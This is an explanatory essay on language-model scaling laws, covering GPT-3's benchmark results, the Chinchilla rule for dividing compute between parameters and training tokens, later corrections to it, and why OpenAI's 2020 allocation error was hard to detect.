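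In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk and colleagues used LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, to argue against scaling. Doubling the model size from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG had added only 1.5 percentage points, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% with a zero-shot prompt and to 86.4% with a few-shot prompt. But Bisk and colleagues were about right on how much model size helped. From 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, zero-shot accuracy rose by 3.7 points, or about one point per doubling. Much of the gain over the old record came from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model that the answer had to be a single word. With them, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1%.

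The team also measured how well people could recognize generated text. About 80 participants per model judged whether a person or a machine had written news articles of around 200 words. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words from the largest model.

### Arithmetic and other late gains

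Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% at 6.7 billion parameters to 56% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. For three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, most of the improvement came between 13 billion and 175 billion. Counting only exact answers makes such rises look more abrupt, as became clear in the later dispute over emergent abilities, but a user would have noticed the difference. The largest model was far better at arithmetic with a zero-shot prompt than any smaller model was with a few-shot prompt.

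GPT-3 could have memorized the sums, so Brown and colleagues searched its training text for their test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed problems written differently, but memorization is an unlikely explanation for 80% accuracy.

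### Tasks that stayed near chance

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and guessing gives 50%. The team tried several phrasings of the task without success. ANLI is a set of examples that people wrote to defeat language models. On its hardest part, the largest GPT-3 model scored 7 points above chance, and all the smaller ones were at chance. On the harder part of the RACE reading tests, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system.

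Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak at them because it reads only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the context on both sides of each word. If they were right, fixing these weaknesses might require a different architecture and not just a larger model. The smooth fall in average loss did not indicate which tasks would lag.

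### The contamination check

A bug in OpenAI's filter left many benchmark passages in GPT-3's training text. To estimate the effect, the team removed every benchmark item that shared a sequence of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training text, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest of each benchmark.

The filter flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but excluding the flagged items barely changed most scores. On LAMBADA, for example, it flagged 2,209 of 5,153 passages, but accuracy was 86.0% on the rest and 86.4% overall. Many matches were harmless, as in three reading-comprehension tests where the training text contained the source passages but not the questions and answers.

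Two results were more doubtful, and the paper marks both with an asterisk. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles on which GPT-2 had scored 70.7% and GPT-3 scored 88.3%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy fell by 3 points without the flagged items. A model one twenty-fifth the size showed a similar drop, which suggests that it came more from the flagged items being easier than from memorization. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the method can miss the effect of memorization if the remaining items happen to be easier. This is unlikely to have happened on dozens of benchmarks at once, so contamination does not explain the overall improvement.

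### Which results had been forecast

The scaling laws published in January 2020 accurately predicted GPT-3's loss, but they predicted nothing else. For reading comprehension, factual questions and translation, the evidence was that scores had risen with model size across the four versions of GPT-2. Anyone who extended those trends would have expected GPT-3 to do better, but OpenAI had not published a forecast of how much better.

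No published forecast seems to have anticipated few-shot learning of this strength. The GPT-3 paper calls it "plausible" that the ability would grow with scale, but that sentence was published with the results. Branwen called the ability unpredicted, and participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that scale alone had produced it. Reliable arithmetic seems not to have been forecast either, and smaller models' results gave little reason to expect it.

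Small models showed some few-shot learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes learning from a prompt as "mostly absent" in GPT-2, which is somewhat too strong. In the GPT-3 family, the 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, correctly answered 19.7% of TriviaQA questions with a zero-shot prompt and 32.1% with a few-shot one. On LAMBADA, however, examples lowered this model's accuracy from 63.6% to 57.0%, but raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.1% to 78.1%. A researcher experimenting with GPT-2 in 2019 could have found that examples sometimes help, but would probably have underestimated how much they would help a larger model.

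It also remained unclear whether the model was learning new tasks from the examples in the prompt or recognizing tasks it had seen in training. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task, with translation clearly learned in training and unscrambling words more likely learned from the prompt.

### What one run could not settle

GPT-3's loss did not show whether OpenAI had divided its compute well between parameters and training text. All eight models processed the same number of tokens, and only one used the full budget, so OpenAI could not compare different ways of dividing it. A loss on the trend line meant that GPT-3 did as well as the earlier runs had led OpenAI to expect. If those runs shared a flaw, a better division of the budget would have produced a lower loss. GPT-3 predicted new text almost as well as its training text, so it was not overfitted, but that did not show whether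 more text would have helped more than more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla later showed that more text would have helped more.

The run also left open how far the trend would continue. Brown and colleagues thought that pure text prediction would eventually reach its limits and might already be doing so, partly because the loss gives every token equal weight. Several of the workshop's participants expected much larger models to keep improving. In December 2021, DeepMind presented Gopher, a larger model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found a nearly straight line for models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher departed noticeably from it on many test sets, though not on a set of books. The paper leaves open whether Gopher was trained too little or the line really does bend.

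A single exponent may also be too simple. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) fitted the losses of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters as the sum of two power laws and a floor. If that form is right, an exponent such as 0.048 is an average over the range measured, and the slope changes gradually outside that range.

### The forecast for GPT-4

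By 2023 OpenAI could forecast loss over a much larger gap. The largest models in the January 2020 study had used roughly 1/260 of GPT-3's compute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of its results, and it proved highly accurate. The test text was the company's own program code, which was not in the training set.

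For GPT-4, OpenAI built its software and training methods to behave predictably at every size, because tuning a model that large by trial and error was not practical. It had no such methods for GPT-3 in 2020. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published that January, gave a rule for choosing a learning rate, but the rule did not work for a model of GPT-3's size. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance, because the company did not disclose the model's size, data or compute.

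OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short Python programs, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the share of problems solved. The logarithm shows progress even when a small model solves a problem only once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Other abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect task, for example, OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

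## Chinchilla's correction of how to divide compute

By early 2022 laboratories were training ever larger language models on about the same amount of text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 billion. This broadly matched Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra compute into model size. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the advice was wrong, and that in each case a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better for the same compute.

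### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute.

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained each model size, up to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In every run, the learning rate fell tenfold by the end. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, C, they found the run with the lowest loss. The model size in that run grew as C^0.50. The lowest-loss points all lay in the last 15% of a run, so a model did best when its learning rate had almost finished falling.

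Another estimate held compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. Plotting loss against model size at one budget gives an isoFLOP curve. Each curve had a clear valley, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too few tokens. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and found that the model size with the lowest loss grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. Repeating the analysis on C4's web text and on computer code gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

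For the last estimate, they fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted the same sum to much smaller models in 2019. E is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from the formula. With compute fixed, D = C / (6N), so a larger model leaves fewer tokens. Substituting this for D and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

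α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had derived the same condition. Substituting for D again and solving for N gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute. Before rounding, the fitted exponents were 0.339 and 0.285, so N grows as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54.

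| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Range for parameters (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.454–0.455 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, the model grew much faster than the text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference between the two rules mainly to the earlier study's small models and its way of counting parameters.

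Because parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays nearly constant. The ratio estimated from the training curves is 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 for one with 175 billion. Twenty tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two rules at 10²¹ operations, about 0.3% of GPT-3's compute. They trained one model with 4.7 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 rule recommends, and another with 2.8 billion, close to their own estimate. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

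### Chinchilla against Gopher

The full test used Gopher's budget, which DeepMind estimated at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or 1.8 times GPT-3's. The three methods predicted that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text.

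| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE, harder part | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples in the prompt | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA, zero-shot | 81.8 | 81.8 |

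Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score was higher than the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla also beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on TriviaQA and LAMBADA, where Gopher had scored below GPT-3 despite being larger and using more compute.

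The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was trained with an improved optimizer, a more precise copy of its parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer and mixture of text. In tests on a model with 680 million parameters, the changes to the optimizer and precision alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include passages from the test sets, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to language-modelling scores than to MMLU and BIG-bench.

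"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" has only two comparable runs at this scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, with none in between. The result was still strong evidence for the new rule, because DeepMind had correctly predicted from much smaller runs that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would do better. The largest isoFLOP budget was only 1/190 of Chinchilla's.

### A mistake in the fitted formula

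The formula as published implies about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind trained. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They calculated that estimating the exponent as precisely as the published range of 0.454 to 0.455 would take about 600,000 runs.

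Their own fit to the recovered data gave

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

With these constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper had made the published formula even less accurate. The correction strengthened the main conclusion, since all three methods now agreed.

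The new constants also suggest that Chinchilla's lead did not come entirely from the better split. They predict a loss 1.3% lower than Gopher's, while the measured loss on the web pages in the Pile, a public collection of text, was 3.5% lower. The comparison is rough because the two figures refer to different text, but the improved optimizer and the other changes probably account for some of the gap.

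### GPT-3's budget, divided three ways

GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations could have trained very different models. The last column below, calculated with the corrected formula, shows each split's compute as a multiple of what the best split would need to reach the same loss.

| Basis for the split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
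| The 2020 formulas | 510 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI's choice | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 1.0 times |

The figures for the 2020 formulas follow the conversion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which leaves out the correction for batch size. With the correction, the recommended size falls to roughly 300 billion parameters and the multiple to about three. OpenAI avoided most of the waste by choosing a model smaller than either recommended size.

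If GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million, as Gwern Branwen estimated, a better split of compute between parameters and training tokens could have reached the same loss for about $2 million less. Spending the full budget on the better split would have lowered the loss by only about 0.8%. For a model with many users, the cost of using it after training probably mattered more. GPT-3 has 3.4 times as many parameters as the 51-billion-parameter alternative, so it needs about 3.4 times the compute per token.

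Laboratories wasted more compute as they enlarged their models without adding text. By the same calculation, Gopher used about twice the compute needed to reach its loss, and Megatron-Turing NLG about three times. A model of GPT-3's size would have been the best choice only with 12 to 14 times GPT-3's compute budget and around 4 trillion tokens.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much compute a laboratory would have wasted by following the 2020 formulas exactly. It assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct, calculates the loss that the 2020 split would give, and works out how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. The two rules give similar results at the small scales that Kaplan and colleagues studied, then diverge. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2020 split takes 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. At GPT-3's budget, the paper's full formula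 gives a factor of 11, twice the figure in the table, because it uses Chinchilla's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

Even the corrected figure of 5.5 is uncertain, because it assumes that the formula holds at 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unexpectedly high. If such unbalanced runs generally do worse than the formula predicts, following the 2020 advice exactly would have been even more wasteful.

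### Later checks

The sizes of the Chinchilla models are in doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their published dimensions and found differences of up to 15.2% from the reported counts. The discrepancy had little effect on the best ratio, which stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

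They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it nearly constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count did more damage, because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a flaw in the isoFLOP method, which many laboratories have adopted. The method fits a parabola to each isoFLOP curve, but the curve is only approximately a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, it is steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so the fitted minimum is slightly off, even with noise-free data. If every budget covers the same range of sizes around the optimum, the exponent is still right, but every recommended size is off by the same percentage. If the range drifts off centre as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too.

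With Chinchilla's published constants and well-centred data, the parabola method's error is at most about 5%. It can be larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues applied the method to the recovered Chinchilla data and extrapolated to Chinchilla's own budget. Compared with a direct fit of the formula, the resulting split wasted 37.9% of the compute, or 12.5% after they removed unreliable points. For Meta's Llama 3, a much larger run, they estimated the waste at 6.5%, worth about $1.4 million. These errors are substantial, but smaller than the roughly 80% that would have been wasted by following the 2020 formulas with GPT-3's budget.

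The exponent also depends somewhat on which runs are included. When Czech and colleagues fitted the formula directly to Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ operations, they found that the best model size grew as C^0.56 or C^0.57. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the best size grows more slowly at larger budgets, which could explain why small runs give a higher exponent. This slowing also means their rule might still recommend models that are too large.

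The formula itself may need to change. Chinchilla's version simply adds the terms for model size and data. A more general version combines them as

L = E + [(A / N^α)^q + (B / D^β)^q]^(1/q)

which is the same as Chinchilla's when q = 1. When q is large, the loss depends mostly on whichever resource is scarcer. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, obtained q of about 3.7 from models with up to 271 million parameters, and simple addition left an error about three times as large. *Skaling* (2026) also reports that a formula of this kind predicted loss better than Chinchilla's in most of its tests. Kaplan and colleagues had combined the two terms in a similar way in 2020, so part of their approach has returned, though with different exponents.

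### Why later models train on far more text

Few small models now follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected the published figures for 257 models. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for 10 to 100 billion.

Chinchilla's rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but these laboratories also consider the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models for longer than they would under the rule because small models are cheaper to run. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

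According to the corrected formula, the best model for GPT-3's training compute budget has 53 billion parameters. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes 26% more training compute. After training, processing a token takes two operations per parameter, so the smaller model needs half as much compute for each token. It therefore uses less compute in total, including training, once it has processed about 1.5 trillion tokens for its users.

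*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes a stronger case for small models in systems that generate many answers to the same question. A smaller model can produce more answers for the same compute, so the best plan for training and use together is to train a smaller model on more text. The original rule is still relevant to the largest models, which laboratories frequently train near the compute-optimal ratio, according to Czech and colleagues.

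## Whether the allocation error could have been found in 2020

DeepMind reported in 2022 that, as compute increases, model size and training text should grow at the same rate. A mathematics graduate student with a single graphics card had recommended the same thing in June 2019, seven months before OpenAI published its scaling laws. OpenAI's researchers cited that work. Whether they could have found their allocation error depends on its cause, which researchers worked out only in 2024.

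### Warnings in print by January 2020

In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) objected to the common practice of training on the same text many times. He estimated that GPT-2 had made 20 or 100 passes over its training text. He argued that a model should process each passage only once, because text from the internet was cheap to collect. A laboratory that trains this way has to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

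Komatsuzaki trained transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on the Billion Word dataset and plotted their losses against compute. A smaller model has the lower loss at first, but a larger one later overtakes it. The 45-million-parameter model had the lowest loss between its 12,000th and 84,000th training steps. The range that suited all three models was 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter, and he chose 5, a round number near the middle. If the best ratio is the same at every scale, the best model size grows as the square root of compute (C^0.5), as in Chinchilla's rule.

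Komatsuzaki assumed a constant ratio and did not fit an exponent, but his data support the assumption. Between the two points where one model overtakes another, compute rises sevenfold and the geometric mean of the competing model sizes rises from about 28 to 76 million parameters. This gives an exponent of 0.50, which is what a constant ratio implies, though with only two points the close agreement is partly luck.

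His rule would have worked fairly well for OpenAI. For GPT-3's compute, 5 tokens per parameter gives a model with about 100 billion parameters trained on about 510 billion tokens. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, that split needs 1.2 times as much compute as the best split to reach the same loss, while OpenAI's own choice needed 1.6 times as much.

Baidu's learning curves had also supported using more data, although Baidu was studying a somewhat different question. Kaplan and colleagues cited both studies, but they mentioned only "some parallels" between Komatsuzaki's work and their own, such as power-law learning curves, and did not discuss the much larger share he gave to data. Three small models were thin evidence, though, against OpenAI's far larger study.

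In OpenAI's paper, Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a short run might be able to use a higher learning rate than a long one. They had not tried higher rates on runs that stopped early, although the rule for dividing compute depends on how well short runs can do. They called the choice of learning-rate schedule "mostly irrelevant", based on tests of a model with 3 million parameters, where chance alone changed the loss by about 0.05 nats. In the same tests, lowering the rate to zero tended to give a fixed improvement near the end of training. The loss partway through a long run was therefore probably higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop at that point.

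### Five versions of OpenAI's experiment

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, looked for the cause of the disagreement by repeating OpenAI's experiment and correcting it step by step. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, one of which, OpenWebText2, resembles the text OpenAI used. They found the best model size for each of 12 compute budgets, then fitted the exponent relating it to compute. The largest budget was about 1/12,000 of GPT-3's.

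Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to the published 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
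| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last one drops the decay.

The largest change came from counting the compute of a transformer's last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left embeddings out of its parameter count, and because the last layer probably shared its parameters with the embedding table, the layer's compute was left out too. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no compute, but the last layer multiplies by the whole table at every token. OpenAI included this compute in its list of a transformer's operations but left it out of the total. In a model with two layers of width 128, one of the shapes OpenAI trained, the last layer uses 6.4 million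 parameters, while the two layers before it have only 0.4 million together. The omission hardly matters in a model with a billion parameters.

An omission that affects only small models makes the line too steep. Suppose the actual compute grows 10,000-fold while the best model size grows 100-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses nine-tenths of both at the small end and nothing at the large end, compute appears to grow 100,000-fold and model size 1,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.6. The omission also understates the compute that small models use, which makes them look better than they are at small budgets and steepens the line further.

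The warmup caused the next largest error. OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. This was a short warmup for a run of 131 billion tokens, but a model with 5 million parameters should stop after about 100 million tokens if the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. Its learning rate would then have reached only 6% of the maximum. Small models had to train well beyond their best stopping point to finish the warmup, so they appeared to need a lot of text. At larger budgets the warmup no longer caused this delay, so the best amount of text appeared to grow only slowly, leaving most of the extra compute for model size.

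Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup last as many tokens as the model has parameters. They also pointed out that the symptom is visible in one of OpenAI's published charts, where the best number of training steps is close to or below 3,000 at many budgets.

### Why learning-rate decay explained so little

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2022. OpenAI scheduled the learning rate to decay over 131 billion tokens for every model, and used losses from partway through these runs to estimate the results of shorter ones. A run planned to stop at one of those earlier points would already have lowered its learning rate and reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that OpenAI had therefore underestimated how well models do on less text, and that this contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

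When Porian and colleagues gave each combination of model and budget its own decay schedule, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. They later reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate after warmup, so matching the decay to each run was not necessary. Matching it probably made little difference because decay had barely begun in any of the runs that determined the exponent. The best run at each budget used at most 10 billion tokens, and by then OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. The lack of decay raised the loss of all the models at a given budget by roughly the same amount, so the whole isoFLOP curve moved up but the model size at its lowest point hardly changed.

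Hoffmann and colleagues were right that learning-rate decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grew with compute. The explanation Hoffmann and colleagues gave is stronger if "schedule" includes the warmup, although their supporting chart varied only the decay. They also pointed out that most of OpenAI's models were much smaller than theirs. That point has held up well, because the faults in OpenAI's method all shrink as models grow.

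The remaining correction was to tune the optimizer. With OpenAI's batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated the trend to larger ones. Their batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 1.3 million for the largest. For small batches, they also had to change a setting in Adam to average noisy gradients over more steps.

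OpenAI's correction for batch size seems to have worked. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but restored the long warmup and the incomplete compute count, they obtained an exponent of 0.72, almost exactly OpenAI's published 0.73. Those two faults are therefore enough to explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

### Tests with very small models

Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, identified the counting problem from the two published papers alone. If a transformer's depth grows in proportion to its width d, the parameters in its layers grow as d³, while its embeddings grow only as d. The total is therefore

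total parameters = N + ω × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for the Chinchilla models. Below roughly 10 million parameters in the layers, the embeddings are the larger part.

They used this relation to convert the Chinchilla formula to OpenAI's way of counting parameters, then simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. The simulations gave an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. When all parameters are counted, the formula gives 0.46 and 0.51, respectively. So a power law fitted to small models under OpenAI's definition would have had an exponent close to 0.73 even if Chinchilla's rule was exactly right.

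Pearce and Song then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, giving each only 16 tokens of context. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Matching the learning-rate decay to several run lengths, as DeepMind had done, raised the all-parameter exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should fall.

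If each model was trained once at each of four learning rates, these runs took about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/2,500,000 of GPT-3's compute. A single V100, a chip available in 2020, would have finished them in about 14 hours even at 2% of its top speed.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, got a similar result from transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. When they counted embeddings, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. When they left embeddings out, model size grew as C^0.74, with no change to the learning-rate schedule. Their estimate is rough, because the exponents for model size and data should add up to about 1 but add up to 1.13 in the second case.

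Both studies attributed nearly all of the difference to counting, whereas Porian and colleagues still had an exponent of 0.70 after correcting the count. This is partly because Pearce and Song used much smaller models, in which embeddings make up most of the parameters, and did not examine the effect of OpenAI's long warmup. The share attributed to each fault also depends on the order of the corrections. Tuning the optimizer lowers the exponent by about 0.12 before the other faults are corrected but by only 0.07 afterward.

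An exponent of 0.5 is not universal either. Barkeshli and colleagues found preliminary signs that it falls to about 0.42 with maximal update parameterization, a 2021 method of adjusting a model's initial values and learning rates to its width. *Skaling* reports that Chinchilla's formula is inaccurate when model size and data are far out of balance. A careful study in 2020 could have shown that 0.73 was much too high, but it might not have arrived at 0.50.

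### The cost of checking in 2020

Each of Porian and colleagues' experiments with a fixed schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, and tuning the optimizer took another 2.04 × 10²⁰. One experiment and the tuning together took 3.58 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 0.11% of GPT-3's compute and less than a third of what OpenAI needed for one full-length run of the largest model in its scaling study.

The corresponding number of GPU-hours depends on how fast the chips run. OpenAI's V100s averaged 24.6 teraflop/s on GPT-3, but small models usually use a chip less efficiently:

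| Work | Share of GPT-3's compute | V100-hours at 24.6 teraflop/s | V100-hours at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment with existing settings | 0.05% | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| One experiment plus tuning | 0.11% | 4,000 | 8,100 |
| All of Porian and colleagues' runs | 1.0% | 34,000 | 68,000 |

The experiment with tuning would have cost between $6,000 and $11,000 at about $1.40 per V100-hour, the price implied by Gwern Branwen's estimate for GPT-3. A hundred V100s could have finished it in two to three and a half days. A research project also includes repeated experiments and false starts, so the last row is a more realistic guide. Its cost is between $50,000 and $100,000.

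Porian and colleagues later calculated that tuning models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough to find similar settings, with a fourteenth of the tuning compute.

The experiment's likely benefit was much larger than its $11,000 cost. A better split could have saved about $2 million of GPT-3's estimated $5 million cost, so even a 1% chance of that saving would have justified the experiment. Researchers' time would have added to the cost, but what they learned would also have applied to every later model.

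None of this required chips, text or software that OpenAI lacked. The error was therefore detectable in advance with the means of the day.

### Why the error was easy to miss

A badly chosen model size causes only a small rise in loss. By OpenAI's formula, models from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Adding 20% more compute lowers the loss by only 0.9%, or 0.027 nats for a model at 3 nats, which is barely more than the random variation of about 0.02 nats between OpenAI's runs. A single comparison of two sizes in this range could easily have made the worse one look better.

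Even a direct test between the two rules might have been inconclusive. The smaller model did better in DeepMind's test at 10²¹ operations, but the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.009 nats. A team that expected random variation of 0.02 nats would have had reason to discount a gap that small.

The flatness of the loss curve near the best model size is less of an obstacle when researchers fit a trend across many compute budgets, because random errors in the estimated best size partly cancel. OpenAI's errors were systematic, so they did not cancel. The results still fell on a straight line, with no scatter to suggest that anything was wrong.

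The faults also nearly cancelled in OpenAI's forecast of loss. In Porian and colleagues' runs at small compute budgets, correcting the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats. OpenAI's settings therefore overstated the loss that small models could reach, while its incomplete count understated the compute they used. On a graph of loss against compute, the curve from OpenAI's settings almost coincides with the fully corrected one. This helps explain why GPT-3's loss was close to the prediction even though the rule for choosing its size was wrong.

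Anyone who had tried a much shorter warmup on a small model with a small budget would probably have noticed the improvement of 0.5 nats, which is ten times the largest random variation OpenAI reported. OpenAI had tested different schedules, but mainly to see how models performed after long training, when the warmup no longer mattered.

Henighan and colleagues found similar exponents for images, video and mathematics, but this was not an independent check because, according to Porian and colleagues, the study used the same incomplete compute count and a long warmup. It is still an open question whether model size and data should grow equally for images.

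### What the later researchers already knew

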